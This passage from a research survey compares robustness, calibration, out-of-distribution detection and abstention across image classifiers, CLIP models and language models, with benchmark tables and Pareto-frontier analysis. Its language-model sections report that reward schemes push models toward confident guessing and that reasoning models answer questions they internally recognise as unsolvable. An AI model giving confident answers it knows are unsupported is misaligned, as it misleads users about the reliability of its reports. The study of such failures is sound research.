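In the last column of the detection results, where Places is the unfamiliar data, pre-training on ImageNet-21k beats pre-training on JFT by 1.1 points, even though JFT is far larger. The plain transformer shows the same reversal. Tran and colleagues describe Places as unlike both pre-training sets, whereas the "unfamiliar" classes in the CIFAR tests are everyday objects that the network has probably seen during pre-training. The CIFAR tests may therefore overstate how well a pre-trained network would detect something new to it. However, the low scores on Places could also mean that scenes are hard to separate from ImageNet photographs.

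Li and colleagues make the stronger claim that scaling up the model and its data does not remove the basic mismatch between classifying known classes and recognising unknown ones. Using features from four ImageNet networks, they trained a linear classifier to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The classifier was trained on examples of both, an advantage no real detector has, but it still could not separate the two groups clearly on difficult image sets. They treat its remaining error as irreducible for any method that uses those features. That goes too far, because a non-linear classifier might do better.

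Another of their experiments shows why good features may not be enough. Restricting a distance-based detector to the most informative directions in the features raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped with one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so developers can't choose them without knowing what the system will encounter. This limit is consistent with the Plex results, because detection can keep improving with scale and still fall well short of perfect.

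Pre-training also helps less when the new task looks different. Tran and colleagues fine-tuned their models to diagnose diabetic eye disease from retina scans and compared them with the best single network of an older design that had trained only on such scans:

| Model | Accuracy, familiar scans | Accuracy, scans from another country |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on retina scans | 90.9% | 86.8% |
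| Pre-trained on JFT, no extensions | 88.7% | 85.5% |
| Pre-trained on JFT, with Plex extensions | 90.0% | 88.8% |

The plain pre-trained model was worse on both sets, and only the one with extensions did better on the foreign scans. The models' confidence was also a poor guide on the foreign scans. When the researchers let each model pass its least certain cases to a doctor, accuracy on the remaining cases rose at first but fell beyond a certain rejection rate, so some of the models' most confident answers must have been wrong.

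### Vision-language models

A vision-language model learns from images paired with text. CLIP, the best-known family, has one network that turns an image into a vector and another that does the same for a caption. Training makes the vectors of matching pairs similar and those of mismatched pairs different. To classify a photograph, the model compares the photograph's vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on labelled images from the task.

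In the comparison by Hesse and colleagues, zero-shot models were as accurate on restyled images as on clean photographs, while ordinary models kept only 56% of their clean accuracy. On the restyled images, zero-shot models scored about 74% and ordinary models about 45%. Part of this gain must come from having seen such styles in training, since web images include many drawings and paintings. But 14 of the 15 models with the highest accuracy on restyled images were vision-language models, and the best of them reached 87%, compared with 79% for the best other model trained on a similarly large collection. Learning from text therefore seems to help beyond the effect of having more data.

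The same models were 7 points less accurate on clean images and slightly less robust to corruption, and their calibration error was nearly eight times as high. A model can therefore be more accurate on sketches and paintings but less accurate under noise and blur.

The gain in class balance, from 0.79 to 0.90, is harder to interpret. Half of that score depends on how much average confidence varies between classes, so a model whose average confidence is equally low for every class scores 1.00 on that half. If its accuracies score 0.80, the combined score is $\sqrt{0.80 \times 1.00} = 0.89$. Some of the apparent improvement in fairness could therefore come from bad calibration.

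### Why CLIP models differ in calibration

Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, compared 83 CLIP models with 127 other ImageNet classifiers on robustness, calibration and OOD detection. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) extended the comparison to 128 CLIP models, 84 zero-shot and 44 fine-tuned on ImageNet.

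Earlier work described CLIP as well calibrated, based mainly on models trained on WIT, the image collection of CLIP's developers. Tu and colleagues found that models trained on an 80-million-image subset of LAION, a public collection of web images, were much worse calibrated than ordinary classifiers. They also found that models trained on different subsets of LAION differed in calibration even when their accuracy was similar.

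The training dataset also affected detection. Among zero-shot models trained on the same dataset, the more accurate ones were better at rejecting unfamiliar images. But on three of the sets of unfamiliar images, models trained on WIT did better than equally accurate models trained on LAION. For CLIP models with transformer image encoders, careful filtering of the training data improved accuracy and detection but not calibration.

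After temperature scaling, Tu and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP models were better calibrated than the other groups, including fine-tuned CLIP models. They fitted a temperature for each model on half of the ImageNet validation images and tested on the other half and on several altered datasets. The scaling also improved the calibration of zero-shot CLIP models on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers mislabel them, but did not clearly help other models there.

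Hesse and colleagues report a large calibration error for vision-language models, but they scored the models' confidences without such a correction. Much of that error is therefore probably due to confidence that is too high or too low overall. A developer with some labelled images can correct much of it by fitting a single number, so it is a much smaller drawback for them than for a developer who has no labelled images and must use the model as it is.

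Changing the wording of the class descriptions can also move the axes in different directions, even when the network stays the same. CLIP's developers combine 80 phrases per class by averaging them. In a test with five models, using only "a photo of a" plus the class name lowered both accuracy and calibration error. In the same test, a set of five phrases gave better detection than all 80 on one collection of scenes.

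### What fine-tuning can damage

Fine-tuning a CLIP model on ImageNet usually raises its ImageNet accuracy, because training adjusts the features to those classes and that kind of photograph. But the model may come to rely less on shape and more on cues that fail on other kinds of images, such as fur texture, which is missing from line drawings. Training with cross-entropy also raises the model's confidence, and this increase can extend to images it misclassifies.

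Tu and colleagues found signs of both effects. Standard fine-tuning lowered the shape bias of one CLIP model from 0.575 to 0.401 and of another from 0.473 to 0.345. They also compared seven pairs of models fine-tuned at different image resolutions. In every pair, the higher-resolution model had lower shape bias and was 1 to 6 points less accurate on style-altered ImageNet images, while its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images was equal or up to 2 points higher.

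Fine-tuning consistently raised both accuracy and calibration error across Tu and colleagues' test sets. They wrote in the earlier paper that calibration error fell, but under a heading that describes the result as a trade-off, and the later paper states that it rose. Models pre-trained on larger labelled datasets showed no obvious conflict between accuracy and calibration, so higher accuracy does not always come with worse calibration.

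Results for out-of-distribution detection are mixed. Some fine-tuned models were worse than zero-shot models at rejecting unfamiliar images, but the two groups also used different scoring rules. The zero-shot models used a score based on the similarity between an image and the class names, while the fine-tuned models used maximum softmax probability (MSP).

A comparison among fine-tuned models avoids that problem. Some were first fine-tuned on ImageNet-12K, a larger subset of the full ImageNet collection, and then on the usual 1,000 classes. They detected unfamiliar images better than the others on every set tested, but were no more accurate or better calibrated. Tu and colleagues suggest that the broader range of classes preserves more general features. The intermediate set may also contain some of the classes that the test counts as unfamiliar, which would make the gain less useful in practice.

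### Fine-tuning methods that try to keep both

Several methods try to keep the broad features of the original model while adapting it to a task. LP-FT trains only a new final layer before fine-tuning the whole network, so that a random final layer doesn't distort good features in the early steps. WiSE-FT fine-tunes normally and then averages the weights before and after, $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$:

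$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the original model, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the fine-tuned one. Intermediate values can keep part of the original's robustness and part of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning. FLYP fine-tunes with the same kind of image-text loss used to pre-train CLIP, treating class names as captions. PromptSRC keeps the network's weights fixed and learns additional inputs to it.

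Tu and colleagues judge LP-FT and WiSE-FT well balanced. Both raise the calibration error, but temperature scaling brings it back down. FLYP raises accuracy but remains overconfident even after temperature scaling, while PromptSRC preserves both accuracy and calibration. In a separate test, fine-tuning on ImageNet photographs with an image-text loss left the shape bias almost unchanged (0.575 to 0.561 for one model), whereas fine-tuning on the same photographs with the standard loss had reduced it. The choice of loss therefore seems to cause the shift towards texture, but preventing that shift does not by itself prevent overconfidence.

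*Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduces CaRot, a fine-tuning method meant to improve both accuracy and calibration on altered images. The experiments compared CaRot with standard fine-tuning, LP-FT, FLYP and Lipsum-FT, using a medium-sized CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet. Averaged over five altered datasets, including sketches, renditions and photographs of objects in unusual positions, CaRot was 1.51 points more accurate than the best existing method and had an ECE 1.23 points lower. It also outperformed the other methods across the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

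These gains are modest, but accuracy and calibration both improved, so fine-tuning can make a model more accurate on altered images without worsening its calibration. The evaluation covered only accuracy and calibration. CaRot's effect on out-of-distribution detection would need a separate test, because the choice of fine-tuning data in the CLIP comparisons changed detection without changing calibration.

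## Language models: post-training, calibration and declining to answer

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict the next piece of text (a token) in a huge collection of writing. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant. It can make the model better at answering hard questions, but it also changes how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy and how often it declines to answer.

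### The axes for text

For language models, corruption robustness corresponds to accuracy on prompts that are reworded or contain noise, such as a typo or an irrelevant sentence in a maths problem.

Calibration applies to two kinds of confidence, which can differ for the same answer. One is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer, such as the letter B in a multiple-choice test. The other is stated confidence, the number the model writes when asked how sure it is.

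Abstention means declining to give a definite answer, for example by replying "I don't know" or pointing out that information is missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much of a drug to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

Abstention and OOD detection both involve recognising inputs that the model should not answer in the usual way. But an OOD detector tests whether the input is unlike the training data, and the question about the dog is ordinary. A question in a rare dialect about the chemical symbol for gold is unusual but easy to answer. Whether to abstain can also depend on what a particular model has learned. A model may be able to answer "When was Einstein born?" but not the same question about an obscure chemist, although the two look almost identical.

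### Calibration before and after post-training

Language models are pre-trained with cross-entropy, a proper scoring rule, so the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one. If a phrase continues with "Monday" 70% of the time, the best prediction gives "Monday" a probability of 70%. Image classifiers trained with the same loss become overconfident, probably because they see the same labelled images hundreds of times, whereas most pre-training text is repeated far less often.

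*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measured calibration at the level of meaning, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. It found that base models were well calibrated, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. For Mistral-7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses, both trained with cross-entropy, were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of responses and widens the gap between the preferred one and the rejected one, so true probabilities do not minimize its loss.

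OpenAI's GPT-4 report of 2023 contains an early example of the change. Its plots, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reprint in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and matched it less closely afterwards.

Developers can correct much of the miscalibration that post-training causes. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a calibration error of 19.5% after DPO. Temperature scaling reduced it to 11.3%, and fine-tuning with an added calibration loss reduced it to 2.4%. Training on the calibration loss alone brought the error close to zero, but accuracy fell to 25%, the level of random guessing.

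Stated confidence can be much worse calibrated. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports an ECE of 62.4% for GPT-5-mini on a task about the emotional tone of sentences. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated confidence to the chance of being right, reduced it to 0.5%. The Brier score after scaling was 0.130. A model that is right 15% of the time would score about the same by always stating 15% confidence, so the corrected confidence probably does little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

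### Why a calibrated base model makes things up

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argued that a base model that predicts text well should produce some hallucinations even under ideal conditions. Kalai and colleagues extend the argument to prompts and "I don't know" responses. They turn the model into a classifier of true and false statements, which accepts a statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability. In simplified form, their bound is

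$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of generated statements that are false, and $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the classifier's error rate on an equal mix of true and false statements. The ratio of valid responses to false ones is $|V|/|E|$, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration.

A question about someone's birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones. If the classifier is wrong 10% of the time and $\delta$ is zero, the model must produce false statements at least 19% of the time. A model that made no errors would need a $\delta$ of at least 19%.

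This impossibility claim concerns a special kind of calibration. $\delta$ compares how often the model produces high-probability statements with how often they occur in the training text. An assistant that says "I don't know" more often than the phrase appears in that text would be miscalibrated in this sense, even if every confidence it stated were accurate. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

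### How rewards encourage guessing

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model answers questions with known solutions, and a program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and anything else 0. If the model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing therefore earns more on average whenever $p$ is above zero.

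A common post-training method generates several responses to the same question, then reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average and discourages those below it. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and that out of 32 responses, 4 are right, 20 are wrong and 8 abstain. The average reward is 0.125, so right answers score 0.875 above it, while wrong answers and abstentions both score 0.125 below it. This training step therefore reinforces lucky guesses and discourages abstaining as much as answering wrongly.

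Benchmarks create the same incentive for developers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. Suppose a model is certain of 600 answers in a test of 1,000 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses, it gets about 700 right and 300 wrong, and ranks above an otherwise identical model that abstains on those 400 questions and makes no mistakes.

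Now let a wrong answer cost $c$ points. Guessing beats abstaining only if

$$p - (1-p)\,c > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of 1, abstaining pays below a confidence of 50%. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75%, and with 9 it is 90%. To set a chosen threshold $t$, the penalty must be $t/(1-t)$. (Kalai and colleagues give this formula but list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%. The correct value is 3.)

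In the test of 1,000 questions, a penalty of 1 gives the guessing model 400 points and the cautious one 600. In the training step, the penalty lowers the average reward to −0.5, so abstentions now score 0.5 above average and training reinforces them.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the penalty for wrong answers to the instructions for each question in existing benchmarks. A model could then adjust how readily it answers to suit the penalty, and a single model might be best at every penalty level. If the penalty is unstated, a model that answers more readily will do better when the penalty is low, and one that declines more often will do better when it is high.

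### Abstention after reasoning training

AbstentionBench is the broadest test of whether accuracy and abstention conflict in practice. Kirichenko and colleagues gathered 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, alongside answerable ones. The unanswerable questions include some with false premises, some with missing details and some with no known answer. The researchers made some maths and science problems unanswerable by deleting the information before the final question. They tested 20 models and used another language model to classify each response as an abstention or not. Its classifications matched human labels 88% of the time.

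The main measure is recall, which is how often a model abstains when it should. Two comparisons isolate the effect of reasoning training, which teaches a model to write out long chains of thought before answering. One compares Llama 3.3 70B with its reasoning version, DeepSeek R1 Distill, and the other compares Qwen 2.5 32B with its reasoning version, s1.1. On average, abstention was 24% worse in the reasoning versions. It worsened even on maths and science questions, where s1.1 had become more accurate. The reasoning models often invented details that were missing from the questions.

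These two comparisons do not directly test the effect of the reward, because both reasoning models learned by imitating worked examples from other models. Better evidence comes from Tülu 3, a model series whose developers released a version from every stage of post-training. Imitation and preference training improved abstention in most categories, though not on questions with missing context. The final RLVR stage then made abstention worse, as expected from the reward calculation.

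Raising s1.1's reasoning budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens increased its accuracy, but its abstention did not improve on one set of maths problems and got worse on another. Changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 had mixed effects. Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well, whereas OOD detection in image models improved steadily with scale.

The models seem to recognise more unanswerable questions than their answers indicate. Kirichenko and colleagues found chains of thought that expressed uncertainty but still ended in a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain. A system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) that described when to abstain raised recall without a significant loss of precision, the share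 of abstentions that are appropriate. So part of the problem seems to be how the models use the information they have. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can fix the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

### Adding calibration to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, change the reward so that it depends on stated confidence too. Their method, RLCR, has the model write an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence $q$. With $a = 1$ for a right answer and $a = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

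$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

The subtracted term is the Brier score, another proper scoring rule. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, claiming 100% confidence earns 1 point when the answer is right and −1 when it is wrong, an average of −0.4. Stating 30% earns 0.09 on average. In general, honest confidence $q = p$ is best, and gives an expected reward of

$$p - \big[p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2\big] = p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

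Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, so in theory the calibration term does not reduce accuracy.

Some proper scoring rules lack this property. If a logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, the expected reward is $p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$. This is negative for any $p$ between zero and about 65%, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0. On a hard question, the model would therefore do best by deliberately giving a wrong answer. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded scoring rule avoids this if the reward for being right is large enough.

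RLCR does not directly teach a model to abstain, because "I don't know" with a confidence of zero earns a reward of 0, less than the $p^2$ from even a poor guess. The model should keep answering but report low confidence, and the surrounding system can then withhold answers whose confidence is below a threshold.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, the researchers removed one or both of those paragraphs. They then tested the models on HotpotQA and on six datasets they had not trained on:

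| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | New datasets, accuracy | New datasets, ECE | New datasets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 53% | 54% | 53.3% | 40% | 54% |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 37% | 50% | 53.9% | 46% | 50% |
| RLVR with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 7% | 66% | 53.9% | 24% | 58% |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3% | 69% | 56.2% | 21% | 68% |

On HotpotQA, RLCR is about a point less accurate than ordinary RL (RLVR) but has a much lower calibration error, and on the new datasets it does better on every measure. Damani and colleagues write that ordinary RL hurts calibration. It did so on the new datasets, where accuracy barely changed, but on HotpotQA it lowered the ECE from 53% to 37%, probably because accuracy rose by 23 points.

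The comparison with plain RLVR also favours RLCR, because the RLVR model was not trained to state its confidence. Pairing RLVR with the separate confidence model gives a fairer comparison, though it requires running a second large model. RLCR is only slightly better than this combination on HotpotQA.

In a second experiment, on maths problems, RLCR matched RLVR's accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%) and cut the ECE from 26% to 10%. The separate confidence model did equally well on ECE and was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones (AUROC of 78% against 67%). On other kinds of question, RLCR cut the ECE from 49% to 25% but was 1.6 points less accurate than RLVR. A version first trained to imitate 500 worked examples had a lower ECE, 18%, but its accuracy fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%. Damani and colleagues suspect that the imitation stage made the model lose some of its knowledge.

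Removing the written analysis from RLCR raised its ECE on HotpotQA from 3% to 9%, while prompting the RLVR model to write such an analysis only reduced its ECE from 37% to 34%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the reward. RLCR's ECE on new datasets is still high, at 21%, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

### Training for abstention

*Abstain-R1* (2026) rewards abstention directly, training a model to decline unanswerable questions and explain what is missing. During reinforcement learning, abstention and the quality of the explanations improved, while false refusals increased only slightly. Accuracy on answerable questions also rose, though much less than abstention, so the loss seen in Tülu 3 is not a general consequence of reinforcement learning.

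A later study, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), obtained inconclusive results when it trained models to abstain through reinforcement learning. It had more success leaving the answers unchanged and training a separate selector to decide which ones to show. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, the selector allowed more questions to be answered, and a smaller share of those answers were wrong. On a second dataset, NQ, confidence ranked answers better than before, but the system still scored below zero because the researchers had calibrated the confidence on another dataset.

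### Accuracy and abstention in current models

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis reports accuracy and abstention together for AA-Omniscience, its set of difficult factual questions. As karozieminski explains in a newsletter, the hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including abstentions. A rate of 80% therefore does not mean that 80% of all answers are wrong.

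*AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives accuracies of 39% for GPT-5 and Grok 4 and 16% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, with hallucination rates of 81%, 64% and 26%. These figures imply the following results per 100 questions, with scores for three different penalties:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 39 | −10 | −109 |
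| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 39 | 0 | −78 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 16 | −6 | −50 |

Grok 4 gave as many right answers as GPT-5 and 10 fewer wrong ones, so a model can reach GPT-5's accuracy with less guessing. Claude 4.5 Haiku is less accurate than either, but it becomes the best choice when the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 1.3 points.

The hallucination rate can mislead when accuracy changes. Suppose a model gets 40 questions right and 20 wrong and abstains on 40, a rate of 33% (20/60). If its successor correctly answers 20 of the questions on which the first model abstained, the rate rises to 50% (20/40) with no additional errors. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 7 points higher on AA-Omniscience than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. Higher accuracy may explain part of that rise, but probably not all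 of it, because the outlet also reports that Opus 5 answers more often when uncertain.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a similar shift. When asked factual questions without access to sources, the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score is slightly lower, but the difference is within the error bars. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, defines the net score as correct answers minus incorrect ones. If that definition still applies, the extra answers were right about half the time, so they make the model more useful only if a mistake does less harm than a correct answer does good.

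In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reported that Gemini 4 Carbon led both Artificial Analysis's general index and version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, where it scored 54 on a scale from −100 to 100. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that its 4.2% hallucination rate was the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If the definitions are unchanged, these figures imply that the model answered about 56% of the questions correctly and 2% incorrectly, and declined to answer 42%.

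A leading model can therefore be accurate and still abstain on most of the questions it would get wrong. But these comparisons are between different models, so we cannot tell from them which part of the training made the difference. Scores from the two versions of the benchmark are also not directly comparable.

### Missing joint measurements

Kirichenko and colleagues measured accuracy and abstention, and Damani and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration, including on new datasets. Neither group measured all three or tested whether its results hold when the same question is reworded. Kirichenko and colleagues cite separate work on this kind of robustness, including tests of how easily irrelevant details distract models from maths problems.

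A joint test would matter most for methods that train models to abstain. Outlier exposure made some image classifiers uncertain about altered pictures of familiar classes, and abstention training could have a similar side effect. A model that learns to decline maths problems with a missing sentence might also decline a complete problem in unusual wording. To check, researchers could ask every question in several wordings, with and without the necessary information, and record each answer, stated confidence and abstention.

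## Comparing methods on a Pareto frontier

Measuring several axes on the same models gives each method several scores, and often no method is best on every axis. Most methods have a setting that controls how strongly they act, such as the weight of an outlier loss, the $\alpha$ of label smoothing or the attacker's budget in adversarial training. A table with one row per method compares only one setting of each, so a difference between two rows may come entirely from the settings.

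### Steps of a fair comparison

To compare the methods themselves, researchers need a curve for each one:

1. Fix the training data, the architecture and the amount of computation.
2. Choose the axes, with a metric and test set for each, before seeing any results.
3. Sweep each method's strength upwards from zero, with the same number of settings for every method.
4. Tune everything else on validation shifts that differ from the test shifts.
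5. Repeat every setting with several random seeds.
6. Plot the settings that no other setting dominates, with error bars on each axis.

Published comparisons often skip some of these. For example, Zhang and colleagues trained POEM and DPN from scratch for 200 epochs with outliers present throughout, but for most other methods they fine-tuned an already trained network for 10 or 20 epochs. The gap between POEM and energy fine-tuning therefore reflects both the difference in method and POEM's longer training on outliers.

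The number of settings matters because the best of many noisy results looks better than it is. Zhang and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.58 points between runs in their ordinary network's accuracy under noise. If all settings of a method were equally good and each was run once with that much variation, the best of five would look about 0.7 points better than it is, and the best of 20 about 1.1 points better.

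Tuning on the test shifts creates the same bias. Hendrycks and colleagues tried nine combinations of two PixMix settings, the maximum number of mixing rounds and a parameter that shapes the random mixing weights, and scored each on the CIFAR-100 test images and their corrupted versions. Corruption error ranged from 30.5% to 31.6%, and the combination used in the CIFAR experiments had the lowest. Even if they chose it based on these scores, that choice could account for at most about one point of PixMix's 4.9-point lead over AugMix. It would be cleaner to tune on ImageNet-C-bar, a set of ten other corruptions that they also used, and test on ImageNet-C. OOD detection similarly needs separate sets of unfamiliar images for training, tuning and testing.

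Unequal tuning can also favour a new method. Zhang and colleagues chose different loss weights and margins for DUL depending on the known classes and the outliers, but left the weights of outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning at their standard values of 0.5 and 0.1.

### A sweep of two outlier losses

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues did vary those two weights, using CIFAR-10 with ImageNet-RC as the outliers. They report one value for each setting, in percent, and lower is better throughout:

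| Outlier exposure: weight | Error under noise | FPR95 | Energy fine-tuning: weight | Error under noise | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.55 | 35.15 | 0 | 9.55 | 20.57 |
| 0.0005 | 13.58 | 8.36 | 0.0001 | 9.46 | 14.69 |
| 0.005 | 15.48 | 6.37 | 0.001 | 10.32 | 13.54 |
| 0.05 | 17.97 | 5.71 | 0.01 | 16.43 | 8.15 |
| 0.5 | 18.53 | 5.60 | 0.1 | 24.38 | 6.11 |

With a weight of zero, the outliers do not affect training. The two FPR95 values differ because one detector uses the MSP and the other uses the energy score.

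The two curves cross. Energy fine-tuning is better at low error, where no other setting comes close to its result of (9.46, 14.69). Outlier exposure is better at low FPR95, where its (15.48, 6.37) dominates energy fine-tuning's (16.43, 8.15). The joint frontier consists of six settings: energy fine-tuning with weights of 0.0001 and 0.001, and outlier exposure with all four non-zero weights. Which method is better depends on how much error under noise a developer can accept.

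Most of the benefit of outlier exposure comes from a very small weight. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.0005 cuts FPR95 by 27 points and adds 4 points of error. Raising it a thousandfold from there cuts FPR95 by less than 3 more points and adds another 5 points of error. The sweep has no setting between 0 and 0.0005, where FPR95 falls most. Outlier exposure with a weight of 0.0001 might match energy fine-tuning at low error, so the crossing of the two methods' curves could partly reflect the choice of weights.

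Judging by the sweep, a lower weight for outlier exposure would probably have narrowed DUL's lead in the main comparison considerably without closing it. There, DUL reached an FPR95 of 5.89% with no loss of accuracy under noise, while outlier exposure with its standard weight lost almost 15 points. In the sweep, outlier exposure reached an FPR95 of 6.37% with about 6 extra points of error and 5.71% with about 8.

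### A baseline that does not match

Zhang and colleagues state that the sweep used the same settings as another of their CIFAR-10 experiments. That experiment's results match the main comparison, but the sweep's results do not. The network without outlier training has an error under noise of 9.55% in the sweep and 12.65% in the main comparison, a gap of more than five times the standard deviation between runs. Its FPR95 with the energy score is 20.57% in the sweep and 32.45% in the main comparison.

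The two methods also rank differently in the sweep and the main comparison. With the standard weights, outlier exposure dominates energy fine-tuning in the sweep. In the main comparison, energy fine-tuning dominates outlier exposure, with an error of 20.97% versus 27.43% and an FPR95 of 3.61% versus 6.63%.

The sweep may have started from a different trained network or used a different noise level. The rise in error along each curve is probably real, since it is 9 points for outlier exposure and 15 for energy fine-tuning. Which method does better at any given error is much less certain, and settling it would require repeating the sweep from several starting networks.

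### Hypervolume

Researchers sometimes reduce a whole curve to one number, the hypervolume. They choose a reference point that is worse than the results of interest on every axis. The hypervolume is the size of the region of results that are better than the reference point but that at least one of the method's settings dominates. With two axes, it is an area. For undominated settings with errors $e_1 < \dots < e_m$, FPR95 values $f_1 > \dots > f_m$ and a reference point $(E, F)$,

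$$\text{hypervolume} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} (e_{i+1} - e_i)(F - f_i), \qquad e_{m+1} = E$$

Settings that are worse than the reference point on either axis don't count. For energy fine-tuning and a reference point of (25, 25), the area consists of four strips:

$$0.86 \times 10.31 + 6.11 \times 11.46 + 7.95 \times 16.85 + 0.62 \times 18.89 \approx 225$$

The result depends on the reference point:

| Reference point (error, FPR95) | Energy fine-tuning | Outlier exposure |
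|---|---|---|
| (25, 25) | 225 | 214 |
| (20, 15) | 34 | 53 |

With a reference point of (25, 25), energy fine-tuning's low-error settings add a lot to its score, even though their FPR95 is around 14%. With (20, 15), they add very little, because their FPR95 is only just below the 15% limit. Researchers could therefore make either method the winner through their choice of reference point, without changing any measurement.

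The ranking can also depend on the scale of the axes. Giving FPR95 as a fraction instead of a percentage shrinks both areas by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Using its logarithm changes the ranking. With the reference point still at (25, 25), outlier exposure then has the larger area (16.0 against 14.0), because the logarithm gives more weight to the step from 8% to 6%.

A sensible reference point is the worst result a user would accept on each axis, chosen before the experiment. If a user would accept at most 20% error and 15% FPR95, the second row of the table applies.

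### How many methods are undominated by chance

As the number of axes grows, a method is more likely to beat each rival on at least one axis, so being undominated means less. If all scores were random and independent, one method would beat another on a given axis half the time, so it would dominate the other on five axes with probability $1/2^5$, or about 3%.

Bentley, Kung and colleagues (1978), in *On the average number of maxima in a set of vectors*, treated the general problem. Let $M(n,d)$ be the expected number of undominated methods among $n$ methods on $d$ independent axes without ties. Then

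$$M(n,d) = M(n-1,d) + \frac{M(n,d-1)}{n}, \qquad M(n,1) = M(1,d) = 1$$

To see why, take the method that is worst on the last axis. It can't dominate any other method, so removing it doesn't change which of the other $n-1$ are undominated. Every other method beats it on the last axis, so it is undominated exactly when none of them dominates it on the remaining $d-1$ axes, which has probability $M(n,d-1)/n$.

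For eight methods, the recursion gives:

| Independent axes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number undominated, of 8 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 7.9 |

If eight methods had random scores on five axes, about 6.7 of them would be undominated on average. A new method's place on the frontier in such a comparison is therefore, by itself, almost no evidence of its quality.

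Comparing more methods doesn't solve the problem. For 326 models on nine independent axes, the recursion gives about 258 undominated models. Ilienko and Jin (2026) prove in *Pareto points in growing dimensions* that the expected number of dominated points among $n$ points falls to about one when the number of axes reaches roughly $2.9 \ln n$, which is about 6 axes for eight methods and 17 for 326.

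These figures assume that the axes are independent, but real axes usually are not. Fewer methods are undominated when good scores tend to go together, and more are when the axes conflict. An unusually small frontier therefore suggests that good scores go together, but a large one is weak evidence of a trade-off because independent axes would also produce it.

### The frontier in the PixMix experiments

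Hendrycks and colleagues compared eight training methods on the two CIFAR datasets, measuring corruption error, consistency, error under attack, calibration and OOD detection. On each dataset, only PixMix and outlier exposure are on the Pareto frontier. Outlier exposure has the best OOD detection, and PixMix has the best result on the other four measures (tied with AugMix for consistency on CIFAR-10).

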